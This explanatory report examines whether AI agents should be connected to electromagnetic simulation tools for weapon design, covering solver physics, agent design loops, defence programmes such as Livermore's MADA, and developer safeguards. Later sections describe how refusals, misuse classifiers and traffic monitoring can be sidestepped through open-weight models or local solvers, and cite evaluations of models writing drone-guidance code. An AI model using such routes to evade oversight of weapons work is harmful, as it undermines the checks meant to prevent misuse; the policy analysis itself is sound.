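# Whether AI Systems Should Have Access to Electromagnetic Simulation Tools for Weapon Design

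## What electromagnetic simulation tools do and how an AI gets access to one

Electromagnetic simulation tools are computer programs that predict how electric and magnetic fields behave in and around an object before anyone builds it. Engineers use them to design phone antennas, radars, electric motors, medical scanners and circuit boards. The core component is the electromagnetic solver, which computes the fields from the object's shape and materials. Solvers are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same program can help engineers design antennas for phones and for military radars.

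Operating a solver used to require a trained engineer, but by 2026 AI agents could do much of that work. An AI agent is a language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, that repeatedly calls software, reads the result and chooses the next step. The question of whether such agents should have access to solvers for weapon design has three parts: whether access speeds up the design of weapons, who may have it, and where a company or a government could apply control. The answers depend a good deal on what a solver does, what a run costs and how an agent gets access to the program.

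### Inputs and outputs

*Opportunities and Challenges of Computational Electromagnetics Methods for Superconducting Circuit Quantum Device Modeling* (Elkin, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern common to all these programs. The user supplies a three-dimensional model of the device, the properties of its materials (how well each conducts and responds to electric and magnetic fields) and the sources, such as a current fed into an antenna or a radio wave arriving from outside. The solver then uses Maxwell's equations, the four laws that govern electricity, magnetism and radio waves, to compute the resulting fields. *Introduction to Electromagnetism* (Shreyber, 2021), a course given at the physics laboratory CERN, states them as follows.

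| Law | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss's law | $\nabla \cdot \mathbf{E} = \rho/\epsilon_0$ | Electric charges are the sources of the electric field. |
| No magnetic charges | $\nabla \cdot \mathbf{B} = 0$ | Magnetic field lines always close on themselves. |
| Faraday's law | $\nabla \times \mathbf{E} = -\partial \mathbf{B}/\partial t$ | A changing magnetic field produces an electric field. |
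| Ampère's law | $\nabla \times \mathbf{B} = \mu_0 \mathbf{J} + \mu_0\epsilon_0\, \partial \mathbf{E}/\partial t$ | Currents and changing electric fields produce a magnetic field. |

Here $\mathbf{E}$ is the electric field, $\mathbf{B}$ the magnetic field, $\rho$ the charge density and $\mathbf{J}$ the current density, while $\epsilon_0$ and $\mu_0$ are constants known from experiment. The operator $\nabla\cdot$ measures how strongly a field spreads out from a point, and $\nabla\times$ how strongly it circulates around one. Faraday's and Ampère's laws together explain radio waves, because each changing field produces the other and the disturbance travels outward from its source. A simulation that includes this wave behaviour is called a full-wave simulation, and modelling antennas and radar requires one.

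The raw output is a set of field values for every point in the model, but engineers mostly want a few numbers derived from it. Antenna gain compares the power an antenna sends in a given direction with what an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions would send. The reflection coefficient gives the share of power that bounces back from the antenna into its feed line. Engineers quote it in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which −10 dB means that a tenth of the power returns and −20 dB means a hundredth. For motors and magnets, engineers usually want the force, which they can calculate from the Lorentz law. The force on a charge $q$ moving at velocity $\mathbf{v}$ is $\mathbf{F} = q(\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{v} \times \mathbf{B})$. Summing this force over all the current in a motor's windings gives the torque on the shaft.

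### The main methods

Maxwell's equations hold at every point in space, but a computer can handle only a finite number of unknowns. Simulation methods differ in how they approximate the equations with a finite set.

The finite-difference time-domain method is the simplest to program. The solver divides space into small box-shaped cells, gives each cell its own material properties and replaces every derivative in the equations with a difference between neighbouring values:

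$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x} \approx \frac{E_{i+1} - E_i}{\Delta x}$$

Here $E_i$ and $E_{i+1}$ are the values of one field component in two neighbouring cells, a distance $\Delta x$ apart. The solver then steps forward in time, updating the magnetic field from the electric field and, half a step later, the electric field from the magnetic one. Meep, a free solver, works this way. As Meep's *Introduction* explains, one advantage of the method is that a single run with a short pulse gives the response over a whole band of frequencies. Its weakness is in representing geometry, since a curved surface becomes a staircase of boxes. The cells must also stay rectangular, so refining the grid around one small part creates a band of needlessly fine cells across the whole model.

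The finite element method copes better with complicated shapes. The solver fills the volume with a mesh of small tetrahedra and writes the unknown field as a sum of simple known functions, each of which covers only a few neighbouring tetrahedra:

$$\mathbf{E} \approx w_1\mathbf{f}_1 + w_2\mathbf{f}_2 + \dots + w_N\mathbf{f}_N$$

The functions $\mathbf{f}_1$ to $\mathbf{f}_N$ are fixed in advance, and the solver finds the weights $w_1$ to $w_N$. It requires Maxwell's equations to hold on average over each small region, which produces a matrix equation with $N$ unknowns. Each function overlaps only with its neighbours, so most entries in the matrix are zero, and this keeps large problems manageable. Elkin and colleagues rate finite elements among the most powerful and practical ways to solve Maxwell's equations, and note that for conventional devices the results very often agree closely with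 measurements on the finished hardware.

The method of moments solves only for the currents or charges on an object's surfaces, which leaves empty space out of the calculation. It uses a formula for the field of a single point source to work out how each patch of surface acts on every other patch. The matrix is smaller than a finite element matrix for the same object, but none of its entries can be ignored, so memory and computation grow quickly with the number of patches. Fast algorithms that group distant patches together have largely solved this problem and made the method the usual choice for accurate simulation of objects many wavelengths across. Memory is still a constraint, however. In *What's new in Simcenter Feko 2026.1*, Siemens advertises memory savings of up to 87% on its own benchmark examples and presents them as a way to fit larger antenna arrays and vehicle models onto existing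 machines. For objects hundreds of wavelengths in size, engineers often trace rays, much as in optics, instead of computing a full-wave solution.

Motors, transformers and permanent magnets need something simpler. Their fields change slowly, so wave effects hardly matter, and a magnetic simulation leaves them out. Elbadry, Guarino and colleagues (2026), in *Immersed boundary-conformal isogeometric methods for magnetostatics*, show the reduction for slowly rotating machines: if one can neglect the currents and fields that rapid change would induce, Maxwell's four equations shrink to two,

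$$\nabla \times \mathbf{H} = \mathbf{J}, \qquad \nabla \cdot \mathbf{B} = 0,$$

with $\mathbf{B} = \mu\mathbf{H} + \mathbf{B}_r$ connecting the two magnetic quantities. The factor $\mu$ describes how readily the material magnetises, and $\mathbf{B}_r$ is the field that a permanent magnet keeps without any current. Real machines are harder than this linear version suggests. The response of iron levels off in strong fields, which is one reason why Egger, Engertsberger and Radu (2024), in *On the convergence of higher order finite element methods for nonlinear magnetostatics*, treat the nonlinear equations as the normal case for electric machines and power transformers.

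### Why cost limits design

Accuracy is expensive, and the time-stepping method shows why most clearly. In each time step, information on the grid can travel only from one cell to the next. If light would cover more ground than that in the same time, the calculation cannot follow the physics and the numbers blow up. For cubic cells the time step $\Delta t$ must therefore satisfy

$$\Delta t \le \frac{\Delta x}{c\sqrt{3}},$$

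where $\Delta x$ is the width of a cell and $c$ the speed of light. The limit is sharp. Jin, Yu and Fan, in *Time step size and CFL condition in FDTD*, a lecture from the solver company Flexcompute, show a simple one-dimensional pulse that behaves properly with a step just under the limit and diverges when they lengthen the step by 2%.

Halving the width of the cells replaces each one with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 smaller cells. It also halves the permitted time step, so the solver needs twice as many steps to cover the same period. The work therefore increases by a factor of 8 × 2 = 16, or 2⁴. *Biological Cell Resonators* (2017), a study of microscopic light-trapping spheres, gives the same fourth-power rule. Its simulations used cells 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the available hardware limited their accuracy.

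A four-minute run would take a little over an hour after one halving of the cell size, 17 hours after two and eleven days after three. *From Prompt to Prototype* (Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues, 2026) reports three to five minutes for each fine-mesh full-wave run on a satellite navigation antenna, so four minutes is a realistic starting point. The problem is worst for devices that combine very small and very large parts. Elkin and colleagues give the example of a quantum chip whose details require cells of 0.1 micrometres. The stability limit then forces a time step of about 0.2 femtoseconds, although the 5 GHz signal would need a sample only every 10 picoseconds, so the solver takes some 50,000 steps for each one the signal needs.

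This rule doesn't apply to finite elements or the method of moments, but both require solving a matrix equation. The simplest way of doing that takes a thousand times as much work for ten times as many unknowns, and Elkin and colleagues put the practical limit for general-purpose solvers of this type at between 10,000 and 100,000 unknowns. Beyond that, the software has to guess a solution and improve it step by step, which can be slow or fail altogether on electromagnetic problems.

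A design also takes many runs. *Antenna Design at a Turning Point* (Mair and Baumgarten, 2026) reports that a recent antenna agent built by Cui and colleagues used about 800 full-wave simulations for each new design. At four minutes each, that is more than two days of computing. Elbadry and colleagues estimate that preparing a mesh for a complicated machine can also take several hours or even days of manual labour, and they regard this as an obstacle to automation by AI agents too.

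An agent can save the human hours between simulation runs, and it can reduce the number of runs by choosing them well, but each run still takes as much computation. The benefit depends on how a project's time is divided between running simulations and the human work between them.

### Civilian and military uses

Engineers use solvers mostly for civilian work. Phone designers use them to fit several antennas into a thin case without one disturbing another. Makers of MRI machines use them to design magnets and radio coils, and to estimate how much energy a patient's body absorbs. Car companies simulate motors and parking sensors, and chip designers look for interference between neighbouring wires. Elkin and colleagues wrote their review for builders of quantum computers.

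The military uses depend on the same physics. Radar designers simulate antennas that find and track aircraft, ships and missiles. Aircraft and ship designers estimate a vehicle's radar signature, which is how visible it is to an opponent's radar. Engineers also design antennas for jamming equipment, which denies an opponent the use of radio or radar. High-power microwave weapons are meant to disable electronics at a distance, and railguns are meant to launch projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of explosives. Navies use magnetic simulation to reduce how much a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, because sea mines can detect the disturbance.

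Vendors sell the same product to civilian and military markets. Siemens describes its Feko solver as a tool for communication, radar, satellite and sensing systems, and the radar may be for a car or a warship. The input file contains shapes, materials and sources, but not the purpose of the design.

### One pass through the agent loop

Mair and Baumgarten, of the University of Innsbruck, published a small example that shows each step of an agent's work. The agent received a single request to design a flat "patch" antenna for 2.45 GHz, the frequency of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, on ordinary circuit-board material 1.6 mm thick. The antenna had to reflect no more than a hundredth of the power (−20 dB) at that frequency, and the agent had to verify the result with a full-wave simulation. The request did not mention any particular tool.

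The agent, a Claude model running in the coding program Claude Code, read the descriptions of the functions in the simulation package Hertzon and picked one made for patch antennas. If a package has no such function, the agent writes a script instead. Here the function built the model, including its shape, materials, feed and simulation settings, and took the starting dimensions from a textbook formula. When the solver ran, the simulated antenna resonated at 2.43 GHz, which was slightly too low. At 2.45 GHz the reflection was −9.1 dB, so about 12% of the power came back.

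Based on that reading, the revision shortened the patch by 0.17 mm and made the notch for its feed line 1.36 mm shallower. A second full-wave simulation gave a reflection of −21.3 dB, less than 1% of the power, which met the specification. The optimisation took 93 seconds and the whole session about six minutes.

The language model interpreted the request and chose the function, but an ordinary numerical optimiser inside Hertzon calculated the new dimensions. The task was easy because the antenna had a standard shape for which a dedicated tool already existed. With less familiar antennas, the agent has to propose the shapes itself, and each of Mair and Baumgarten's harder trials took 23 to 74 simulations and several hours.

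An earlier paper, *RadioSim Agent* (Hussain and Brennan, 2025), described the loop as a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing, and turned a simulator of radio reception in cities into a function that a small language model could call. Asked about a transmitter above Munich, the agent extracted the coordinates from the sentence, ran the simulator once and described the resulting map, without revising anything. A year later, hardware designers are interested in agents because of the revision step.

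### Surrogate models

An agent that runs a solver differs from a surrogate model, a neural network trained on simulation results to predict new ones quickly, which industry also calls "physics AI". *A Comprehensive Review of Large Language Models for Nanophotonics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by role. A surrogate approximates the relation between a structure and its physical response, while an agent places a model in a loop with planning, memory, tools, observations and a stopping rule. An agent may plan the work and use either a surrogate or a true solver for the physics.

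A surrogate answers far faster than a full simulation because it does not solve Maxwell's equations. For the same reason, it can make errors that a solver would not. Zhang and colleagues caution that even with broad pre-training, a language model adapted for use as a surrogate may violate Maxwell's equations or fail outside the range of its training data. Designers therefore still need a solver to check a surrogate's predictions.

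An agent needs access to the solver at every turn of the loop, while a surrogate needs it only to produce the training data and again for checking. In between, the surrogate is a file that anyone with a copy can run without a solver licence.

### Scripts and the Model Context Protocol

An agent can reach a solver by two routes, the older of which is the scripting interface. Engineering programs have long accepted written commands in place of mouse clicks, so that an engineer can vary a dimension fifty times overnight. A language model that writes code can write those commands too. Heinrichs and colleagues let an agent operate CST Studio Suite, a commercial full-wave solver, along with a circuit simulator and a circuit-board layout program, entirely through scripts. None of the vendors had to add any AI feature. The agent's only special preparation was two short documents on scripting the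 simulators, which agents had written in earlier sessions.

A vendor that wanted to keep AI agents from using its solver would have to restrict the scripting that its ordinary customers depend on.

The newer route is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common standard that lets a program describe its functions to an AI agent and lets the agent call them. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares it to a USB-C port, which connects many kinds of devices. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), divides the work among a host (the AI application), a client (the connector inside it) and a server (the program that offers functions, or "tools"). Hertzon's patch designer was one such tool. A July 2026 revision, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), removed standing sessions, so a server that has to keep something between calls, such as a half-finished antenna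 model, now gives the agent an identifier to send back next time.

MCP servers already exist for the big commercial solvers. Glama, an online directory, lists one for CST that passes the agent's calls to CST's scripting interface, so using MCP often amounts to scripting with more clearly labeled commands. Glama also lists one for Ansys Electronics Desktop that covers both a full-wave solver and a magnetic one. Vendors have started to help too. In September 2026, the simulation company COMSOL explained on its blog (*Blog Posts Tagged AI*) how to connect OpenAI's Codex agent to its software, using fluid flow as the example. MCP saves the agent some guesswork and makes its requests easier to log, but it doesn't let the agent do anything with a solver that a good script couldn't.

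### Where someone can grant or refuse access

A working set-up has four parts, and each of them offers a point of control.

An AI model's developer can train it to refuse certain requests, or add a misuse classifier, an automatic filter that flags or blocks prohibited requests. Both safeguards depend on the model running on machines that the developer supervises. A developer gives up that supervision by releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

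The CST server in Glama's directory works only on a computer with a licensed copy of CST, so a vendor that checks customers before licensing its solver also indirectly decides which agents can use it. Licensing does not provide this control over Meep, which is free, or over Hertzon and the finite element solver it runs on, which are open source.

Whoever runs the computer can decide which programs, files and networks an agent may use. These permissions and connections are the agent's tool access. The operator of a large computing centre could in principle also notice unusual jobs, but Heinrichs and colleagues' agent worked on a standard engineering workstation, where no outside operator would see it.

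A company or agency can also control access by vetting users, which means checking a person's identity, institution and purpose before letting them in. Export law already applies a similar test to some software and technical knowledge that crosses borders. The input file does not reveal what a design is for, so checking the person is the most direct way to find out.

A refusal at any of these points stops the work only if the user cannot replace the missing part, and much of the disagreement over policy depends on how easy that is. Supporters of defence use want armed forces and their suppliers to connect agents to solvers because they expect faster design to bring a military advantage. Others want AI companies to withhold weapons design help from anyone they have not vetted. Advocates of legal control want governments to set binding rules on the software and on the weapons it helps to design.

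## The case for connecting AI to simulation tools in defence programmes

Supporters of military use include US defence officials, contractors and scientists at American nuclear weapons laboratories. They mainly expect AI to let engineers try far more designs before building anything. They also want to save scarce experts' time, keep up with rivals and build better defences. Chinese military researchers make much the same case for their own side.

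The published evidence comes mostly from fusion research, aircraft, submarines and mechanical parts. None of the programmes that produced it connects an AI agent to an electromagnetic solver, so for radar, jamming or microwave weapons the case rests on analogy with those fields.

### More designs before metal is cut

Erica Briscoe leads work on AI in engineering design at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. She wants AI to take over design space exploration, the slow search through possible shapes and sizes. In *Physics AI Models Have Potential to Speed Weapon Development*, Tegler (2026) reports her view that AI could run accurate simulations more efficiently and so cover a wider range of designs than any human team.

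A fusion team might pursue three or four distinct design concepts at once. Nuclear Engineering International quotes Jon Belof, a fusion physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, as saying that AI agents could in principle pursue hundreds or thousands. He describes this as a move from the "ensembles of simulations" that researchers run now to "ensembles of ideas".

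Scripts already automate simulation runs, but somebody still has to look at the results and decide what to try next. Belof's claim concerns this step. If an agent can make that decision competently, the number of concepts a laboratory explores will depend more on its computers than on its staff.

### Livermore's fusion design assistant

Belof's team has tested the idea with MADA, the Multi-Agent Design Assistant. MADA designs targets for inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. The project has a military sponsor and purpose, although it is not an electromagnetic weapons project. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, funds it. Fusion experiments reproduce some of the extreme conditions of a nuclear blast without a detonation, according to The Defense Post's *California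 Nuclear Lab Automates Research With AI and Supercomputing*. Nuclear Engineering International lists weapons certification, which means confirming that weapons will perform as intended, among the fields that might later use such agents.

*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the work among several AI agents. A planning agent receives the request in ordinary English and passes tasks to the others. An inverse design agent starts from the result the user wants and looks for a design that would produce it. A simulation agent edits the input files, and a job management agent submits the runs to the supercomputer and collects the results. The team limited each agent to a short list of permitted tools because this proved more reliable than letting it write and run any code.

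MADA simulates the physics with MARBL, a Livermore code that computes several physical processes together and can model a capsule as it implodes. The team runs MADA on two of the laboratory's supercomputers: El Capitan, which can perform up to 2.79 billion billion calculations per second, and Tuolumne, which has about a tenth of that capacity.

In the demonstration the laboratory publicised in August 2025, a designer supplied a hand-drawn sketch of a capsule and a plain-language request. *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025) reports that an open-source language model with extra training on MARBL's documentation turned these into a complete set of simulation inputs, then ran thousands of simulations of variations on the capsule.

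Shachar and colleagues then had the agents improve a design using a surrogate model called Professor, which typically needs about 3,000 MARBL simulations as training data. In each of nine rounds, the agent tried 20 designs on the surrogate and used the resulting plots to decide what to change. By the ninth round, the surrogate, a neural network, predicted that all 20 designs would exceed the threshold for ignition, the point at which the fuel keeps burning by itself. None of the designs was tested in a laser experiment. Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a traditional optimiser would also have succeeded, but they value the agent because it can explain its choices and take advice from an expert during a search.

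### How much time the agents saved

*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the saving. In the first study, the agents looked for designs that would keep the boundary between two materials smooth as a shock wave crossed it, because ripples at such boundaries can spoil a fusion capsule. Using Laghos, a simpler open-source code, they spread 20 trial designs across the permitted range, ran them all at once, and then placed 20 more around the best of the first batch. A combined score for smoothness and speed improved by 10%.

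The study took about 40 minutes. Menon and colleagues estimate that an expert would typically need days for comparable work, though they did not time one. Each simulation lasted about 20 minutes, so running all 40 one after another would have taken more than 13 hours. Running 20 at a time on Tuolumne saved most of those hours, and a human with a script could have done the same. The agents contributed by setting up each case, writing the job scripts, reading the output and choosing the second batch.

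A larger campaign comes closer to Belof's "ensembles of ideas". It used MARBL itself on a ten-variable problem in which a heavy fluid pushes into a lighter one and the goal is to keep them from mixing. After a first sweep of 200 runs, the agents picked the two best designs. They proposed refining each one and running two cross-checks, which would swap certain settings between the designs to test whether the success of each depended on those settings. The campaign totalled 1,800 runs of 10 to 15 minutes each. The best design came from the smallest study, a cross-check with 60 runs, and its mixing score was 27% lower than the best from the first sweep.

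Menon and colleagues argue that standard refinement around the single best starting design would have missed it. That is plausible, and the result is the strongest sign in the MADA work that an agent can choose a useful experiment as well as run one. The claim would be stronger if the team had reported a conventional optimiser's result on the same problem. The team did make such a comparison in a separate test on a surrogate model, where the agents found the best possible design for one objective in all five attempts but missed it for another.

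The team also found that early versions of the agents wasted computing time on badly conceived simulations when they ran unsupervised, so it added a checkpoint at which a person approves each follow-on study. This is an argument for defence laboratories to give AI access to simulation tools while keeping a person in charge of decisions that commit a lot of computing time.

Little of this setup is specific to fusion. The agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, and Menon and colleagues report that writing the servers for it was most of the work of connecting a new program. The same server submitted jobs to Tuolumne for both Laghos and MARBL. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *MADA Setup Reference Card* (2026) directs users to the software on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and walks them through an example with a fluid dynamics solver and a commercial GPT model.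 A team adding an electromagnetic solver could start from one of the servers that already exist for commercial products. The technical part of the analogy therefore holds up fairly well, but MADA provides no evidence on whether agents would choose antenna or radar designs as sensibly as they chose fluid experiments.

### Surrogate models for drones and submarines

In 2026, Luminary Cloud, a start-up in California, announced three surrogate models for defence. One covers collaborative combat aircraft (drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters), and the others cover submarines and pumps. Juan Alonso, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Aerospace America that the models produce results in less than a second, while a simulation would take hours.

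Tegler reports other, equally ambitious claims by Alonso, all of them a vendor's figures for its own product. Alonso says the models are accurate to within 1%, depending on the data behind them, and that customers can build one in a week instead of years. Alonso also says that Luminary's simulation software, which produces the training data, runs a single case 100 times faster than many older industry tools.

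A model this fast must first be trained, and Alonso estimates that the training data for one model takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of simulations. A manufacturer that will test many variations on one type of aircraft can recover that computing time, while a team with a single unusual design may do better to run the solver directly.

Northrop Grumman, a large US defence contractor, is working with Luminary and the chip company NVIDIA on a model for the nozzle of a spacecraft thruster. Han Park, who leads AI integration at Northrop's space division, presents the nozzle as a small first step towards designing larger components and perhaps whole spacecraft. Alonso confirmed to Tegler that the collaboration had not yet produced any hardware. He said Luminary was also working with as many as six other defence firms, which he would not name.

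Government scientists are interested but more cautious. Dan Turner leads an initiative on AI for nuclear deterrence at Sandia National Laboratories, where researchers are using AI tools to design a body for flight tests for a project called Tungsten Rain. He finds these models helpful for generating ideas quickly, but less proven on designs unlike their training data. When Tegler asked whether the models could help field military equipment faster, Briscoe answered, "That's the dream." She expects them to work for simple parts long before they work for complete systems.

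The three Luminary models deal with the flow of air and water. Alonso mentions electromagnetics only in a list of things engineers need to simulate.

### Scarce experts

Simulation takes skill as well as computing time, and supporters see the skill as harder to obtain. One example is preparing a mesh, the manual job that Elbadry and colleagues saw as an obstacle to automation. Livermore's newer version of MADA includes a geometry agent for this job. The agent searches the manuals of two meshing programs for the relevant commands, writes the instructions and tries again when the program returns an error. Menon and colleagues regard some failures as inevitable and stress that clear error messages help the agent recover.

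They describe the result as a better use of experts, who keep control of objectives and costly decisions but no longer do the routine work in between. The MADA studies measure time saved on single tasks, but don't show how many engineers a weapons programme lacks or whether the hours saved go into better designs.

Researchers at Chongqing University addressed the same bottleneck with ChatBearing, an agent that designs rolling bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn with little friction. They published it in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese defence engineering journal. Bearing design has long depended on experienced engineers and much trial and error. ChatBearing calculates the loads, selects a bearing using a database of thousands of records, predicts how long it will last and corrects mistakes along the way. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *AI is massively increasing China’s new weapon development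 speed* reports that design time fell from several hours to under three minutes and that the bearings became lighter overall. It is a Mexican university's summary of a *South China Morning Post* article of 27 May 2026.

The researchers tested the agent on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines and on electric car drivetrains. These are ordinary engineering problems with established formulas and large parts catalogues, so success on them, as on Mair and Baumgarten's patch antenna, is weak evidence about unfamiliar designs. Bearings still matter to armed forces because tanks, missiles, ships and rotating radars all contain them. UDLAP Observatorio Global argues that faster design of such basic parts could help China, which already has a large manufacturing base and many engineers, produce weapons in quantity.

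According to the same summary, Chinese weapons developers work on classified networks that have no connection to the public internet and that most current language models cannot enter. China would have to build separate, secure AI infrastructure before agents could help with sensitive designs. As a result, many experiments are still limited to non-sensitive work. American suppliers face a similar demand, and Luminary planned a version of its models that customers could run on their own premises for classified projects.

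Press accounts of Chinese defence papers need checking against the originals. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military AI had connected itself to Ernie, the chatbot of the technology company Baidu, and Baidu's shares fell by 11.5% in one day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* compared the report closely with the Chinese paper and showed that no such military AI existed. The researchers had only proposed one, and their "experiments" were three prompts typed into commercial chatbots. Developers may overstate their results too. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-analysis company, warns that organisations developing or selling generative AI for intelligence work probably have an incentive to exaggerate its performance. ChatBearing's three-minute figure comes from its developers and reached English-language readers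 through a newspaper.

### The argument from competition

Supporters on both sides say their rivals are already using AI to develop weapons. Wu Ji, a research director at China's National University of Defence Technology, and his colleagues describe a nationwide effort to mobilise defence science. In The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026), they write that "technology has become the central focus of the rivalry" and accuse the United States of using technology controls to contain China. Defense One (2025) reports that researchers at another Chinese military university expect large language models to accelerate weapons development.

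The idea that new technology can give a military the lead is older than today's AI agents. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the Chinese general Liu Guozhi calling the shift to AI-based warfare a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. The Government of Canada's *Chinese military innovation in emerging technologies* quotes Xiao Tianliang, then vice-commandant of the National Defence University, making a similar point about an earlier American technology drive. He predicted that whoever first achieved a breakthrough in disruptive technology would seize the decisive advantage.

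American supporters conclude that restraint at home would give China the lead. That is true only if China is adopting these tools and American restraint would not slow that adoption.

There is ample evidence that China's armed forces want AI in general. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines thousands of requests for proposals that the armed forces published in 2023 and 2024, and finds AI projects in every domain of warfare. However, the requests concern command, communications, surveillance and targeting, and contain much less about how engineers design weapons. An article on the digital newsstand Magzter describes a more direct example, a Chinese university with a military contract to generate underwater drone designs rapidly.

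The evidence on the second condition is mixed. China has capable models of its own, and a dozen military tenders from 2025 refer to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to a Reuters investigation in The Jerusalem Post, which links their popularity to a government policy of depending less on Western technology. American companies cannot withdraw Chinese models from Chinese laboratories, but American models have helped to build some of them. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* reports another Reuters review, which found that researchers who considered commercial models too insecure for classified material had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code. They then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks. Tighter control of American models might have made that work slower or worse,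 but it probably would not have prevented it.

If the argument succeeds, it supports access only for a country's own armed forces and their suppliers, but some supporters plan to release tools more widely. Alonso told Aerospace America that Luminary expected to publish at least two of its three defence models openly so that outside researchers could improve them. Anyone in China could then download them too. Livermore has also put MADA's general framework on a public site. Openness may speed up research enough to justify this, but it makes a lead over rivals harder to keep because they can copy the tools.

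The United States and China also each treat the other's progress as a reason to hurry. Some Chinese analysts cited by the Government of Canada expected American pursuit of disruptive weapons to make the world less secure, while their colleagues were urging China to pursue such weapons too. Competition gives both countries a reason not to stop alone, but it is not evidence that either will be safer after both have sped up.

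### Defences need the same tools

Emil Michael, the US undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, based the case on protection as well as rivalry. In August 2025 he listed modelling and simulation among the uses of AI, along with Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. *DOD Official Says AI, Other Innovations Will Transform Future Warfighting* (Vergun, 2025) also reports that he saw no sense in shooting down drones with missiles that cost millions, and instead recommended directed-energy weapons, which use lasers or microwaves.

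He did not propose that AI agents should design such weapons, but anyone who builds a microwave defence against drones has to design its antennas, which requires an electromagnetic solver. A country that kept agents away from solvers in all military work would also slow its own work on radar, protection against jamming and cheaper ways to stop drones. This is probably the most persuasive reason for giving defence engineers access. Access would not guarantee a defensive result, since a microwave weapon that disables an attacker's drones could also disable a defender's radios.

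Chinese engineers make a related argument about electronic warfare, the contest to use radio and radar while denying them to an opponent. A team led by Li Fukai, of the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, published a paper on the subject in April 2026. Chen reports in *‘New form of war’* that the team believes combining AI with the physics of radio waves would make radars and communications faster and harder to disrupt. In one application, AI predicts hours in advance which frequencies will be best for long-distance radio, which would help Chinese forces stay in contact during a solar storm or an electronic attack.

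Li's work is the closest of these to electromagnetics, but the AI in it helps operate existing radios and does not design new ones. The paper appeared in *Command Control and Simulation*, which also published the study behind the mistaken Baidu report, so the press account of Li's paper should be read with the same care.

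## The case for AI companies withholding weapons design help from unvetted users

Supporters of defence use mainly want access for their own armed forces and suppliers. But AI companies also have many customers they know by little more than an email address and a payment method, and a few of them want help with weapons. One reason to refuse them is that a scarcity of skilled engineers has limited who can build precise weapons, and AI now supplies some of that skill. Another is that the company running the model is well placed to notice weapons work before a design is finished, because users' requests reach its servers.

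Most of the published evidence for both parts comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which is reporting on its own product and safeguards.

### Scarce engineering skill

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests whether models can write drone guidance software, which has historically required rare and expensive experts. Each model received a written brief, basic programming tools and a simulated small drone, and had to write code to steer the drone into a vehicle. After each of 12 simulated launches, the model received the feedback a human engineer would collect from a test flight and could revise its code before the next launch. An antenna agent runs the same loop, with an electromagnetic solver instead of a flight simulator.

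Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 80% of launches against a brightly coloured parked vehicle, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 5%. Across all nine difficulty settings, Opus 5 succeeded on 20% of launches and Sonnet 5 on 0.7%. No model succeeded consistently against a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. In a separate navigation test, every model did poorly when a false satellite signal drifted slowly away from the true position.

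Anthropic considers these scores a lower bound on the models' ability, because the models worked without internet access or a human partner. It acknowledges that simulation cannot replace tests on real hardware, and that its evaluation did not measure uplift, meaning how much more someone achieves with AI than without it. It gives no human engineer's score on the drone tasks. The tests show that the best models can do some of this work alone, but not how much time or expertise they would save a weapons team.

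Anthropic expects more groups to be able to develop their own precise weapons as skill becomes less scarce, although access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint. This argument applies especially well to guidance software, because finished code costs almost nothing to copy. An antenna or a microwave weapon still needs someone to build, power and measure it, so a group that lacks engineers probably lacks other things it needs too. The argument from scarce skill is therefore weaker for electromagnetic hardware than for software, though it still has some force for a group that has a workshop but needs a designer.

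### What the company can see

Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally found weapons work through recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out that a model's developer can find such work in its own traffic. This could give much earlier warning, because hardware turns up only after someone has built it. The company reported six weapons-related cases from China, Russia and Yemen, including software for planning electronic warfare. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) called the report the company's most detailed account of misuse, but its summary of the weapons cases relies on Anthropic's own findings. None of the six descriptions mentions an electromagnetic solver.

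How much of the solver's work a developer would see depends on where each part runs. A model such as Claude or GPT normally runs on servers its developer supervises, even if the solver is on the user's machine. The agent program on that machine sends the model the conversation so far, including any solver output the agent has read, and gets back the next command. For an antenna session like Mair and Baumgarten's, the information would divide roughly like this:

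| Stage | What reaches the AI company | What can stay on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The wording of the task | The larger project it belongs to |
| Building the model | The script or function call | Imported parts and the complete 3D file |
| Simulation | Nothing while the solver runs | Field values at every point |
| Reading the result | The figures or plots the agent opens | The rest of the output |
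| Revision | The next command | Changes the engineer makes by hand |
| Later use | Nothing | The finished design and any further runs |

The company can learn more from a script than from a call to a ready-made function, because the agent has to write the shapes and materials into the script. If the agent instead calls a function that optimises the whole antenna, the company might see only a target frequency and a final reflection figure.

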